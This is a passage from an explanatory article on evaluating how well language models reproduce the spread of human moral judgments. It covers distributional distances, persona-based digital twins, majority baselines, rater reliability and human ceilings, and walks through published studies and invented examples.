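Russo and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by giving the model a randomly drawn set of moral values with each request, weighted by how often people appeal to those values on that topic. The average gap fell from 0.22 to 0.08, which is the noise floor. On the most divided dilemmas, it fell to 0.05, which is surprisingly low because a model whose replies were fair coin flips would average about 0.09 on them. The model's replies may have split more evenly than independent draws do, or those dilemmas may have had far more than 32 judgments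 each. The drop from 0.24 to 0.11 on 300 new dilemmas is easier to believe.

Asking the model more often doesn't lower the floor much, because the human sample stays small. At an even split, the floor falls only from 0.10 to about 0.07 with 320 replies instead of 32. The formula assumes that people judge independently, but commenters on a public forum can read earlier verdicts before writing their own. If some of them follow the crowd, the human shares vary more and the floor is higher than the formula gives.

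Other researchers estimate the floor from the data. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorBench*, repeatedly resampled the human answers to economic games and personality questionnaires to find the smallest Wasserstein distance that could be expected of a model. Across their tasks, the best model's distance was on average 4.6 times this bound. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) instead compared people with people. GPT-5's labels for passages from the debates had a total variation of 0.57 from the human labels, compared with 0.45 between two groups of human annotators.

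### Three ways to obtain a model's distribution

All these distances require the model's share of answers for each option, and the method of obtaining those shares can change the result more than the choice of distance.

Repeated sampling, which Russo and colleagues used, records the answers users would actually receive, but it needs many replies. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) tested it with five replies per question. With so few replies, if a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the measured share for each will be off by 0.19 on average, before counting any noise in the human data. The paper also tested asking five paraphrases of a question once each, which is similar to the marginal action likelihood on a small scale.

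Reading first-token probabilities avoids sampling noise, but in models trained as assistants the probabilities tend to concentrate on one or two answers. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) showed this with a biased coin in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They told a model the probability of heads and asked it to simulate a flip, and the token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated odds. The results were much closer when they asked for 30 flips in a row or for the percentages.

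In the third method, the researcher asks what share of people would choose each answer, and the model writes the percentages. Meister and colleagues compared the three methods on questions about politics, global attitudes and books. GPT-4's average total variation from the human answers was 0.55 with token probabilities, 0.28 with a written sequence of 30 answers and 0.23 with stated percentages. Giving every option the same share would have scored 0.36, so the choice of method determines whether GPT-4 appears better or worse than an uninformed guess. Even 30 draws from the true human distribution differed from it by 0.115 on average.

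The difference between methods persists in models newer than GPT-4. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, used 59 survey questions about the economy. Models either answered freely as survey participants, with another model sorting their replies into the answer options, or estimated the percentages. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct had a total variation of 0.43 when it played participants and 0.19 when it estimated percentages, and Qwen3-14B had 0.46 and 0.21. Claude Opus 4.6, which the study tested only on percentages, had 0.14.

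Grief-Albert and colleagues also tested the base versions of the open models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training as assistants. As participants, the base models did better, with total variations of 0.25 to 0.27, compared with 0.37 to 0.46 for the assistants. One explanation is that assistant training narrows a model to a single character, so a request to play a conservative voter produces the same assistant's impression of a conservative voter each time. Grief-Albert and colleagues note that the results would also fit a simpler explanation, that training reduces variety without creating a single character. *SimBench* (2025), which combines 20 data sets and includes moral decisions, found that training models to follow instructions improved their match with people on questions where people agree and worsened it where people are divided.

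Stated percentages come closest to human answers in these comparisons, but they may not describe how the model itself answers. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and OLMo-3.1-32B to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical member of a given country. On 37% of the questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest token probability. A model's stated percentages could therefore closely match human opinion even when the answer it is most likely to give a user is not the one with the highest percentage.

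Liu and colleagues also found that a flat distribution can score well without reflecting knowledge of people's opinions. With no country mentioned, OLMo-3.1-32B's percentages matched Mongolia second best among 66 countries and regions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian opinion on these questions is spread nearly evenly, and so were the model's percentages. Similarly, a model could look well informed about moral dilemmas that split people evenly by stating 50% each time.

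One proposed method blends the distribution of a model's replies with the percentages it states, so that the most likely reply stays on top while the spread resembles the percentages. Across six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the blend's top answer matched the model's most likely reply on 95.6% of questions, compared with 71.6% for the percentages alone, but total variation from human opinion rose from 0.29 to 0.34. The blend also describes neither what the model replies nor what it predicts about people. For moral judgments, it seems better to report the two separately, since a model may accurately predict that six in ten people condemn a lie while almost always approving of the lie.

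### Whether a model should mirror a population

A small distributional distance is an odd standard for an adviser. Suppose a Reddit commenter answered every dilemma 32 times and never changed their verdict on any of them. Near an even split, the commenter's gap would be about 0.5. Averaged over Russo and colleagues' five consensus bands, a typical commenter's gap would be about 0.34, larger than the GPT models' 0.25 and the Claude models' 0.28. By this measure, nearly everyone on the forum is poorly aligned with the forum, because the measure compares one person's settled opinions with the spread of opinions in a crowd.

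A model that matched the distribution of human answers by varying its own answers at random would also give advice that would seem careless coming from a person. If it accepted the comforting lie 40% of the time, it would match the ten people on item 4 perfectly. But if ten users described the same dying father to it, it would tell about four of them that the lie was acceptable and the rest that it wasn't, even though their situations were the same.

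The case for mirroring is that a model gives moral advice to millions of people, far more than a friend with firm views could influence. If it always sides with a 60% majority, the other 40% will rarely hear their view from it, even though neither side is plainly wrong on most questions like this. This is the central worry for Russo and colleagues, who argue that people facing ambiguous dilemmas benefit from hearing several perspectives.

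That argument supports showing people the disagreement, which a model can do without changing its verdict from one conversation to the next. The preprint acknowledges that users usually see only one reply, and the published version tests a single answer that combines several value profiles. The 100 participants rated these combined answers as reflecting more perspectives than ordinary ones (4.46 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale) and preferred them in 51.6% of comparisons. Such an answer may not contain a verdict, so we can't evaluate it by measuring the distance between shares of verdicts.

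A researcher who uses a model's replies in place of survey answers needs them to vary as much as people's answers do, since too little variation makes a population look more united than it is. Huang and colleagues found that recent general-purpose models' answers varied much less than people's in their games and questionnaires. Claude Opus 5's answers had on average 53% of the human standard deviation, GPT 5.6 Sol's 63% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 70%. Centaur-70B, which has extra training on human responses, reached 93%. Part of the shortfall may be reasonable, because many of the tasks asked for a described person's most likely answer, and such best guesses vary less than people's actual answers. Even a model that matches the human spread exactly may not be able to predict what a particular person will say.

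For a model that gives advice, the more useful measure may be how accurately it states the share of people who hold each view. Suppose a model always condemns the comforting lie but adds that about four in ten people would accept it. Its verdicts are 0.4 away from the human shares, as far off as Model A's, but its description of human opinion is exactly right. If researchers published only the 0.4 distance, the model would look like one that treats the question as settled.

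## Predicting what individual people will say

Four of the ten imaginary people accept the comforting lie in item 4. A model can predict that share exactly without identifying which four accept it. To predict each person's answers, the model needs information about that person, such as a few demographic facts, a record of earlier answers or an interview transcript. A persona is a description that tells a model whom to play, and a digital twin is a model that plays one particular real person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that a startup that grew out of research on twins recently raised $100 million.

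### Scores for single answers

Per-participant accuracy is the share of predictions that match the person's answers. The invented data contain 80 answers to predict, eight from each of ten people. Requiring exact matches is too strict on a rating scale, so Peng and colleagues divide the average gap between prediction and answer by the scale's range and subtract the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.833.

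Accuracy ignores how sure the model was. Log-likelihood per answer takes this into account:

LL = (1/N) Σ log₂ P(y)

Here y is a person's answer, P(y) is the probability the model gave to that answer for that person, and N is the number of answers. A certain and correct prediction adds 0, a fifty-fifty guess adds −1, and a certain but wrong prediction adds minus infinity. If the model gives everyone the same probabilities for a given item and every item has the same number of answers, LL is the negative cross-entropy.

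Information about a person can improve a model's log-likelihood without changing its accuracy. Suppose a woman's earlier answers raise the model's probability that she will condemn the comforting lie from 0.6 to 0.8. The predicted verdict is "unacceptable" either way, so accuracy stays the same. If she does condemn the lie, the log-likelihood of her answer rises from −0.74 to −0.32.

The predictors in the next table use no information about individual people, so each gives all ten people the same probability for an item. The last row is a model that predicts the human share exactly on every item.

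| Predictor | Accuracy of its most likely answer | Accuracy of an answer drawn at random from its probabilities | Log-likelihood per answer | Correlation over all 80 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 87.5% | 87.5% | minus infinity | 0.75 |
| Model B | 82.5% | 82.5% | −0.39 | 0.79 |
| Model C | 87.5% | 63.4% | −0.68 | 0.82 |
| Exact human shares | 87.5% | 83.5% | −0.36 | 0.82 |

A predictor that gives everybody the same verdict on an item can reach at most 87.5%, the same maximum as under the score that credits each verdict with the share of people who gave it. The best log-likelihood without personal information is −0.36.

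### Why pooled answers flatter a model

Predictors that cannot tell one person from another still have high correlations in the last column because most of the variation in the 80 answers comes from differences between items, such as kicking a dog and returning a wallet. These differences account for 0.1675 of the total variance of 0.25, or 67%, and disagreement between people about the same item accounts for the other 33%. A predictor that gives everyone the average answer for each item can therefore reach a correlation of √0.67 = 0.82.

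A pooled correlation mixes two quantities that researchers can compute separately. One is the correlation across items within a person, which compares a person's answers to many items with the model's predictions for that person. It is high when the model orders the items roughly as the person does, and most people order them similarly. For someone who sides with the majority on all eight items, the correlation between their answers and the exact human shares is 0.92. It is still 0.79 for someone who agrees with the majority on six items but is in the minority on the two contested ones, accepting the lie and condemning the tax report.

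The correlation across people within an item compares predicted and actual ratings of a single case. It is high when the people predicted to give higher ratings did so. All four predictors in the table predict the same rating for everyone, so the correlation is undefined, and Peng and colleagues record such correlations as 0.

The difference matters when readers compare published figures. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and computed the correlation across questions for each participant. Peng and colleagues computed it across participants for each question and got much lower values. They argue that their measure is more often the relevant one, since social scientists tend to ask who is more likely to vote for a candidate or buy a product. It is also the relevant one for moral judgment if the researcher wants to know which people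 will accept a lie.

### Matching the crowd and predicting its members

A model that draws each person's answer at random from the exact human shares will reproduce the human distribution, apart from sampling noise. But it will predict individual answers less accurately than a model that always gives the majority verdict. On item 4, the random draw is right with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, while answering "unacceptable" for everyone is right with probability 0.6. Across the eight items, the two methods are right 83.5% and 87.5% of the time. Model A reaches 87.5% by never predicting a minority answer, which a distributional distance penalises.

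A model can exactly match the share of people who hold each view and still predict individual answers very poorly. Suppose four of ten people accept a lie and six condemn it. If a model predicts that four will accept it but picks four who condemn it, it is wrong about those four and about the four who do accept it, so it is right about only two of the ten.

This also affects what counts as a fair baseline. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral answer a 60-question personality test as particular people, based on their Facebook posts. They compared these predictions with the models' answers without the posts and with random draws from the general population's distribution. Random draws are easier to beat than the population average. If people's scores have variance σ², predicting the average for everyone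 gives a mean squared error of σ², while independent random draws give 2σ². A model could therefore beat random draws by predicting the average for everyone, without having learned anything about individuals.

Di Cursi and colleagues found that the posts did not consistently improve the predictions. The models did better on people near the middle of a trait than on people at the ends, for whom the predictions often stayed close to the centre. Because most people are near the middle, predicting close to the centre can be enough to produce a low average error. The study measured personality, but the same problem can arise with moral judgments if a model predicts the average rating of an act for everyone. Scoring people with unusual views separately would expose it.

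Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built personas from Dutch panel members' background data and their survey answers from before 2023, then tested the personas on the same people's later answers. The personas brought the models' distributions of answers closer to the human ones, but their ability to predict individuals' answers remained limited.

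### The same answer for everybody

To find out whether a model has learned anything about individuals, researchers should compare it with a baseline that predicts the same answer to an item for everyone. For verdicts, this is the majority verdict. For ratings, it is the median or the mean, depending on how the study measures error. The model's gain is its accuracy, or its log-likelihood, minus the baseline's. On the invented data, the baseline is 87.5% accurate, so a twin with 86% accuracy would do worse than the baseline. The gain in accuracy could never exceed 12.5 points, and the realistic limit is lower because people don't always repeat their answers when asked again.

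A baseline that predicts each person's verdict from the majority should leave out that person's own verdict, since including it gives the baseline part of the answer it is supposed to predict. In small groups, this can make the baseline fail on ties. If ten people split five to five, removing any one of them leaves a majority for the opposite verdict, so the baseline is wrong about all ten. Using a separate, larger group of raters avoids this.

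Personal information can greatly improve accuracy when one answer predicts another. On item 5, six people in ten accept the report and four condemn it, so predicting the majority verdict for everyone is right for six. Suppose we also know each person's answer on the comforting lie, which four of the ten accept. If those four are exactly the people who condemn the report, we can predict all ten verdicts correctly. If all four accept the report, we can predict eight, and if only two of them accept it, we can still predict only six.

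Researchers often instead compare the same model with and without the personal information. This comparison alone can't show that the model has learned something about a particular person. One American's 20 moral choices also carry information about what Americans in general choose, and a model with a poor estimate of that general pattern could improve by using this information. In that case, another American's 20 choices would have helped just as much.

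### Predicting who gets a kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test on moral choices. It uses a data set of 132 people who each decided 40 cases in which two patients need the only available kidney. The descriptions gave each patient's age, drinks per day before diagnosis and number of dependent children, with random values, so every person saw a different series of cases. Dickerson and colleagues showed a model 20 of a person's choices and asked it to predict the other 20 as if it were that person. They also asked for the same predictions without the examples.

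For comparison, the researchers trained a decision tree (a short sequence of yes/no questions about the patients) and a small neural network separately for each person on the same 20 choices. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. In the second version of the task, people could also choose to flip a coin.

| Predictor | Two options, no examples | Two options, 20 examples | With coin flip, no examples | With coin flip, 20 examples |
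|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.3 | 57.5 | 45.9 | 48.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2 | 64.1 | 51.6 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5 | 64.2 | 47.2 | 54.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 57.2 | 47.5 | 44.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5 | 51.0 | 40.6 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.2 | 58.0 | 44.5 | 47.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9 | 54.4 | 48.2 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9 | 61.0 | 46.6 | 47.4 |
| Decision tree, one per person | | 76.6 | | 71.1 |
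| Small neural network, one per person | | 82.4 | | 76.1 |

With two options, the eight language models averaged 58.6% accuracy without the examples and 58.4% with them. Each figure is based on 2,640 predictions, so chance could move it by about two points. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro improved clearly in both versions, by six and seven points, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 got worse in both. The small network reached 82.4% on the same examples, so they contained enough information to predict people's answers much better than the language models did.

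Dickerson and colleagues conclude that examples in a prompt do not reliably recover individual moral preferences. The scores support this but also suggest a more basic failure. Because every person saw different cases, there is no majority verdict per case to use as a single prediction for everyone. The nearest substitute comes from another experiment in the same paper, which trained one decision tree and one small network on the pooled first 30 choices of all 132 people and tested them on the last ten. The input described only the two patients, so they made the same prediction whoever was choosing. With two options, the tree was right 77.6% of the time and the network 76.6%.

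That is at least 12 points better than any of the eight language models did with personal examples. Even before individual taste is considered, the models were missing what people in general tend to choose. Gemini 2.5 Pro may well have improved by learning some of this general pattern. Other language models learned it through further training on the pooled choices. Qwen3-14B rose from 58.0% to 76.7%, matching the pooled programs.

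The simple programs also look different against the substitute baseline. The personal decision tree, at 76.6%, did no better than the pooled one, so its lead over the language models isn't evidence that it learned anything about individuals. The personal network scored five to six points higher than the pooled programs. This is the only result with two options that suggests someone's own choices carry usable information beyond the crowd's. The gain is approximate because the two experiments tested different choices and used different numbers of them for training. With the coin flip available, the gain was about ten points for the network and seven for the tree. People probably differ widely in how willing they are to leave the decision to a coin, and a program can learn that from a few examples.

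### A person's general leaning

Some of what a model learns about a person may be very simple, such as how often they call a situation acceptable. *SOLAR* (2025) predicts the moral judgments of individual Reddit users by giving GPT-4o relevant material from each user's history. Two of the users call a situation "unacceptable" less than 8% of the time, so a program that always answered "acceptable" would be right about them more than 92% of the time. SOLAR therefore uses macro F1 and reports results for these two users separately.

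A model that has learned only that a person rarely condemns anyone will beat a baseline that predicts the majority verdict for everyone on the cases most people condemn. That gain does come from personal information, but it doesn't show that the model can tell which cases this person would judge differently. A stricter baseline adds the person's usual deviation to the average rating for each case. If people rate an act at −2 on average and this person tends to be one point harsher than others, the baseline predicts −3. Only a gain over this baseline would show that the model had picked up something about the person's view of particular kinds of acts.

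### When different personas give the same answer

A persona can help only if the model's answers depend on it. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, tested whether they do with 1,144 invented people, each described by 26 attributes such as age, nationality, political ideology and hobbies. Eight models played each person and rated 131 ethical scenarios on a five-point scale. Most of the models were open ones from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, some with extra training for role-play, and none was a GPT, Claude or Gemini model.

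Qwen3-4B gave the same rating for every persona on 17 of the 131 scenarios. Xiao and colleagues also computed an effective number of answer options, 1/Σp², where p is the share of personas that chose each rating. It is 1 if all personas agree and 5 if they use all five ratings equally. Qwen3-4B averaged 1.20, about what results when nine in ten personas choose the same rating. At the other extreme, CoSER-Llama-8B, a role-play version of Llama 3.1, averaged 4.27.

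This variety may not reflect the personas at all. Political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's moral ratings, including those of CoSER-Llama-8B. The rest could come from other attributes or from chance in the model's replies. If it comes from chance, it resembles the predictor that draws answers at random. Asking the same persona repeatedly can separate the two. Xiao and colleagues did this for written self-introductions, and in the most varied model, MiniMax-M2-Her, only 17% of the variation in the language came from differences between personas.

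The study has no human ratings of these 131 scenarios, so we can't tell from it whether 0.5% is too low. Among people, too, any one demographic attribute usually explains little of the variance in answers, because people differ much more within groups than between them. The result does show that a researcher can't count on a political label to change these models' moral ratings much. On a personality test, the differences between personas were too large instead. In the models that followed their personas most faithfully, personas high and low on a trait differed by more than six standard deviations, when psychologists already call a difference of two "huge".

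*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 37 models answer workplace questionnaires as assigned personas. For the median model, the spread of answers to an item was about half the human spread. The answers were also too consistent across items, because a persona pushed the models in one direction even on questions that people treat as separate. If the same happened with moral questions, a model given the persona of someone strict about lying would answer as if that person were strict about everything, and its predictions of their views on, say, tax fraud would be worse than if it had ignored the persona.

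### Twins built from interviews and surveys

Twins built from real people's data have more to draw on than twins with invented attributes, and the first results were encouraging. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a study of twins built from panel data, reports that Park and colleagues' interview-based twins reached a normalized accuracy of 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, and 0.86 when they also had survey answers. Twins that had only demographic facts reached 0.74. On economic games, which are closer to moral choices than personality questions are, the figure was 0.66. A second set of twins, built from the Twin-2K-500 data on 2,058 Americans, reached an accuracy of 0.72, or 0.88 when normalized.

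Normalized accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduce their own earlier answers. The second pair of figures implies that people's accuracy in reproducing their own answers was about 0.82. Dividing by a number below 1 raises every score, including those of predictors without personal information. In a later test with other questions, random answers had an accuracy of 0.629, and dividing that by 0.82 gives 0.77.

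Peng and colleagues later tested the twins on harder questions. They invited people from the Twin-2K-500 sample to take part in 19 new studies measuring 164 outcomes, on subjects from fairness and politics to hiring algorithms and luxury goods. GPT-4.1 acted as each person's twin and answered the same questions, with that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions in its prompt.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
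|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model more than 500 of a person's answers raised accuracy by 0.014 over giving it no personal information. The gain over giving it demographic facts was 0.002, which could be chance. The correlation across people rose more, from 0.080 with no personal information to 0.197 with the answers, so the twins separated people a little better. But the higher correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variance between people. The correlation with no personal information is above zero because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question.

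Correlation can rise while accuracy barely changes, because correlation depends on whether predictions rise and fall with people's answers, while accuracy depends on how close each prediction is. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. With demographics only, the model predicts 3 for both. With full information, it predicts 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but leaves each prediction one point off. On a real outcome of this kind, the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. Such twins could help a researcher rank people, but they predict each person's answer only slightly better than demographics alone.

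Without personal information, the model gives the same answer for everybody, and that answer differs from the human average. Even with full information, the twins' average answers were 0.35 human standard deviations away from the human averages. Peng and colleagues calculate that the average of about ten people would be as close. A human baseline therefore needs few people, and a twin that beats the model's default answer may still do worse than this baseline.

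*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) examined how far models simply supply an average answer for each item. Across 133 items, the model's average answers correlated with the human averages at 0.77. Its errors on each item also correlated at 0.71 with the errors that would result from predicting the human average for every participant. We would expect this if the model mostly supplied an average for each item, but it is weak evidence by itself, because a twin with real but incomplete knowledge of people would also err most where people differ most.

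Defenders of twins can point to the interview study, where the gain over demographics was larger, at 0.09 in normalized accuracy. Interviews may capture things that questionnaires miss. Peng and colleagues reply that the interview data aren't public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the questions the twins later answered. Well-known surveys and experiments may also be in the models' training data. Peng and colleagues' own twins showed a strong default effect (a tendency to stick with a preselected option) in a classic experiment but not in a new one. Better models have not closed the gap so far. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation across people in any setup was 0.232.

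Most of these outcomes were not moral judgments, and the results for different subjects suggest conflicting predictions for moral items. The twins' answers correlated more strongly with people's on outcomes about conflict and helping others. The correlation was weaker on political questions, on questions that ask for a positive or negative evaluation, and where people have a reason to give the socially approved answer. Rating an act as right or wrong is a positive or negative evaluation, and there is often a socially approved answer.

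## How well people agree with each other

A model that matches the majority verdict on 80% of a set of moral cases may be doing badly or about as well as anyone could, depending on how much people agree. If people split six to four on each case, a person picked at random would match the majority only about 60% of the time. If nearly everyone agrees on each case, almost any person would beat the model. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) points out that individual people also disagree with the majority label, so a reader can't tell whether a model's score is good without knowing how people would score. The human ceiling is the best score that the disagreement and noise in the human data allow.

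### How reliable an average rating is

Suppose ten people rate 200 vignettes. Another ten people from the same population would produce slightly different mean ratings for the vignettes, so even a model that predicted the population's mean ratings exactly would not match the first group's means perfectly. The reliability of the mean ratings is the expected correlation between the means of two such groups.

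Split-half reliability estimates how well people agree with each other using a single group of raters. The researcher randomly divides ten raters into two groups of five, averages each group's ratings of every item, and correlates the two sets of averages. The result depends on which raters are in which group, so she repeats the split many times and averages the correlations.

Averages over five people are noisier than averages over ten, so this correlation is too low for the full group. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for that:

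R = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Here r is the reliability of one rater, meaning the expected correlation between two people's ratings, and R is the reliability of the average of k raters. A fraction r of the variance in one person's ratings across items is shared by everyone, and the remaining 1 − r is peculiar to that person. Averaging over k people keeps the shared variance and divides the rest by k, so the shared fraction becomes r / [r + (1 − r)/k], which is the same formula rearranged.

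If one rater's reliability is 0.3, the average of five raters has a reliability of 0.68, which is the correlation the researcher would find between the two halves. Putting 0.68 into the formula as r, with k = 2, gives a reliability of 0.81 for the average of all ten. A model that reproduced the shared part exactly would correlate at √0.81 = 0.90 with that average. By the same reasoning, one person correlates at only √0.3 = 0.55 with the average of a very large group.

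| Raters averaged | Reliability of the average | Highest expected correlation with it | Correlation of one further person with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 |

The correction for attenuation uses these reliabilities to estimate what a model's correlation would be without the noise:

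corrected r = observed r / √(R_h × R_m)

R_h is the reliability of the human means, and R_m is the reliability of the model's ratings, which is close to 1 if the researcher averages many of the model's replies. A model that correlates 0.72 with the mean of ten raters has a corrected correlation of 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80, which estimates its correlation with the average of an unlimited number of similar raters. The corrected figure can exceed 1 because the reliabilities are estimates. It also doesn't account for a model being too severe or too lenient.

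The ceiling also depends on the choice of cases. In the invented data, the variance from having only ten raters is 0.009 and the variance of the item means is 0.19, so the reliability of the means is 1 − 0.009/0.19, or 0.95. The highest expected correlation is the square root of that, 0.98. Without the four unanimous items, the reliability falls to 0.84 and the ceiling to 0.92. Model B's correlations on the two sets, 0.97 and 0.88, are just under these ceilings, even though it gets both contested items the wrong way round. Model C's 1.00 is above the ceiling because its ratings are calculated from these same ten people's answers, which no real model would have.

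### How a model can beat nearly everyone

In the example with a reliability of 0.3, the model with a corrected correlation of 0.80 is much closer to the group average than a typical person, whose correlation with it is 0.55. The model's correlation with an individual person is 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.44, which is also higher than the 0.30 between two people. This doesn't require special insight, because a person's ratings reflect some views particular to them, which count as error when the standard is the group average, and the model's ratings contain fewer such views.

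*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used data from 555 Americans who had rated, from 0 to 9, how appropriate everyday behaviour is in particular situations, such as laughing at a job interview. The data covered 555 combinations of behaviour and situation, with about 40 ratings each. The researchers asked models to estimate the average rating for each combination and compared the models' errors with how far each person's own ratings were from the average.

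| Model | Mean absolute error | People with a larger error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

Part of the models' advantage comes from the task. The models could answer with two decimals, and Strimling and colleagues averaged five answers per item. Rounding to whole numbers made little difference, though, and GPT-4.5 still came closer to the average rating than 553 of the 555 people. The larger difference between the tasks is that the models had to predict the average, while the people gave their own opinions. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a rating of appropriateness is mostly a report of a shared norm, so people were in effect estimating the consensus too. That is plausible for laughing at a job interview but much less so for moral judgment, where someone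 who condemns a comforting lie to a dying father may know that others accept it. Strimling and colleagues suggest giving people the same prediction task, which would show how much of the gap comes from the instructions.

GPT-4.5's error also looks less impressive when compared with a perfect predictor's, which would be about 0.26 points because the human averages had a typical standard error of 0.32. GPT-4.5's error is more than twice that. With 40 ratings per item, the same standard error implies that individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 2 points. The average of six or seven new people would then be about as close to the human average as GPT-4.5 was, although no single participant was that close.

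A typical person's ratings are about 1.6 points from the average on these items, so the model that comes closest to the average doesn't rate like a typical person. The models' errors were also correlated (0.29 to 0.60), so when one rated a behaviour too high, the others tended to as well. For example, three of the four rated reading in church as much less appropriate than people did, perhaps because their ratings reflected reading a novel, while people pictured a hymn book.

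A model is not a better judge than a person just because its ratings are closer to the average. If nearly everyone in a town approved of beating children, the few who objected would be furthest from the average, and a model that predicted the town's ratings perfectly would score higher than all of them.

The same effect can mislead researchers who compare how well a model agrees with an average to how well individuals agree with each other. In *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes*, Li, Zirikly and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate the severity of depression described in 77 clinical notes. The psychiatrists agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.77 to 0.78, and GPT-4o agreed with their average at 0.85. But if kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, a fourth psychiatrist should agree with the average of the first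 three at about 0.84. GPT-4o's agreement with single psychiatrists ranged from 0.70 to 0.83, depending on the psychiatrist and the prompt. It did about as well as another psychiatrist would, as Li and colleagues conclude.

### The best possible score on split verdicts

Labels need a different ceiling, because no prediction can match every voter when people split on an anecdote. Lourie and colleagues developed one for their Reddit anecdotes called BEST (Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus). It estimates the score of an oracle that knows how likely a randomly chosen commenter is to give each verdict on each anecdote, but doesn't know the actual votes. No predictor could be expected to do better than this oracle on cross-entropy. But nobody knows these probabilities, and an anecdote with three votes gives only a rough idea of them.

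The method treats the votes on an anecdote as random draws from the anecdote's unknown probabilities. It then fits a Dirichlet distribution to the vote counts of all the anecdotes together. This distribution is a standard formula for how such sets of probabilities vary from case to case. For each anecdote, the method combines this general pattern with the anecdote's own votes to get a range of plausible sets of probabilities. Finally, it averages the scores the oracle would get under these sets, weighted by plausibility.

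Suppose there are only two verdicts, and the fitted pattern is that every share of "acceptable" from 0 to 1 is equally common. Three people vote on an anecdote, and all three choose "acceptable". This is quite likely even if only 80% of people accept the act, so the method averages over all the possible shares and gives a cross-entropy of 0.25 (with natural logarithms, which Lourie and colleagues use). If it assumed from the three votes that everybody accepts the act, an oracle would predict them with certainty, and the cross-entropy would be 0.

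On the test anecdotes, BEST gives a macro F1 of 0.707. People reached only 0.490, because a single person often holds a minority view. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that always choosing the most likely verdict is not optimal for every metric, so 0.707 is a target rather than a strict upper limit.

The ceiling is more informative for cross-entropy, where lower scores are better. On the anecdotes in the development set, a program that ignored the text and always predicted the overall shares of the five verdicts would score roughly 1.13. The best version of RoBERTa, a 2019 model, scored 1.03, and BEST is 0.74, so RoBERTa covered only about a quarter of the distance from the program's score to BEST. On the pairs of short actions, it covered about three fifths of that distance, with scores of 0.69 for a program that ignores the text, 0.57 for RoBERTa and 0.50 for BEST.

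Lourie and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the oracle's true score. Its estimates were off by 0.1% for cross-entropy in a simulation of the anecdotes, and by 3.1% for macro F1 when each example had only three votes. But the simulations drew votes independently. If forum commenters follow earlier verdicts, opinion will look more united than it is and the ceiling will be too high.

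### A moral study with a ceiling and one without

Machidon and colleagues report that their three best models matched the majority verdict on 88% to 89% of items, and that pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 88%. The models seem to do as well as people, but a reader who saw only the models' scores would take the remaining 11% to 12% as mistakes.

A majority is a steadier target than one other person, so it is fairer to compare the models with a fourth annotator judged against the same majority. Based on the published figures, a fourth annotator would match the majority about 93% of the time if all the items were equally contentious, and 88% if the disagreement came entirely from items that split people evenly and everyone agreed on the rest. The true figure is probably somewhere between, so the three models are at or a few points below the level of another annotator. The models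 also agreed with each other on 91.2% of items, more than people did.

Sauter and Schirmer do not report in the main text how well people agreed with each other. On the 20 dilemmas that 132 people also judged, GPT-4o-Mini chose the same one of three classes as the pooled human answers 65% of the time, DeepSeek-v3 60% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 50%. People would not have reached 100% either, so these scores are less poor than they look.

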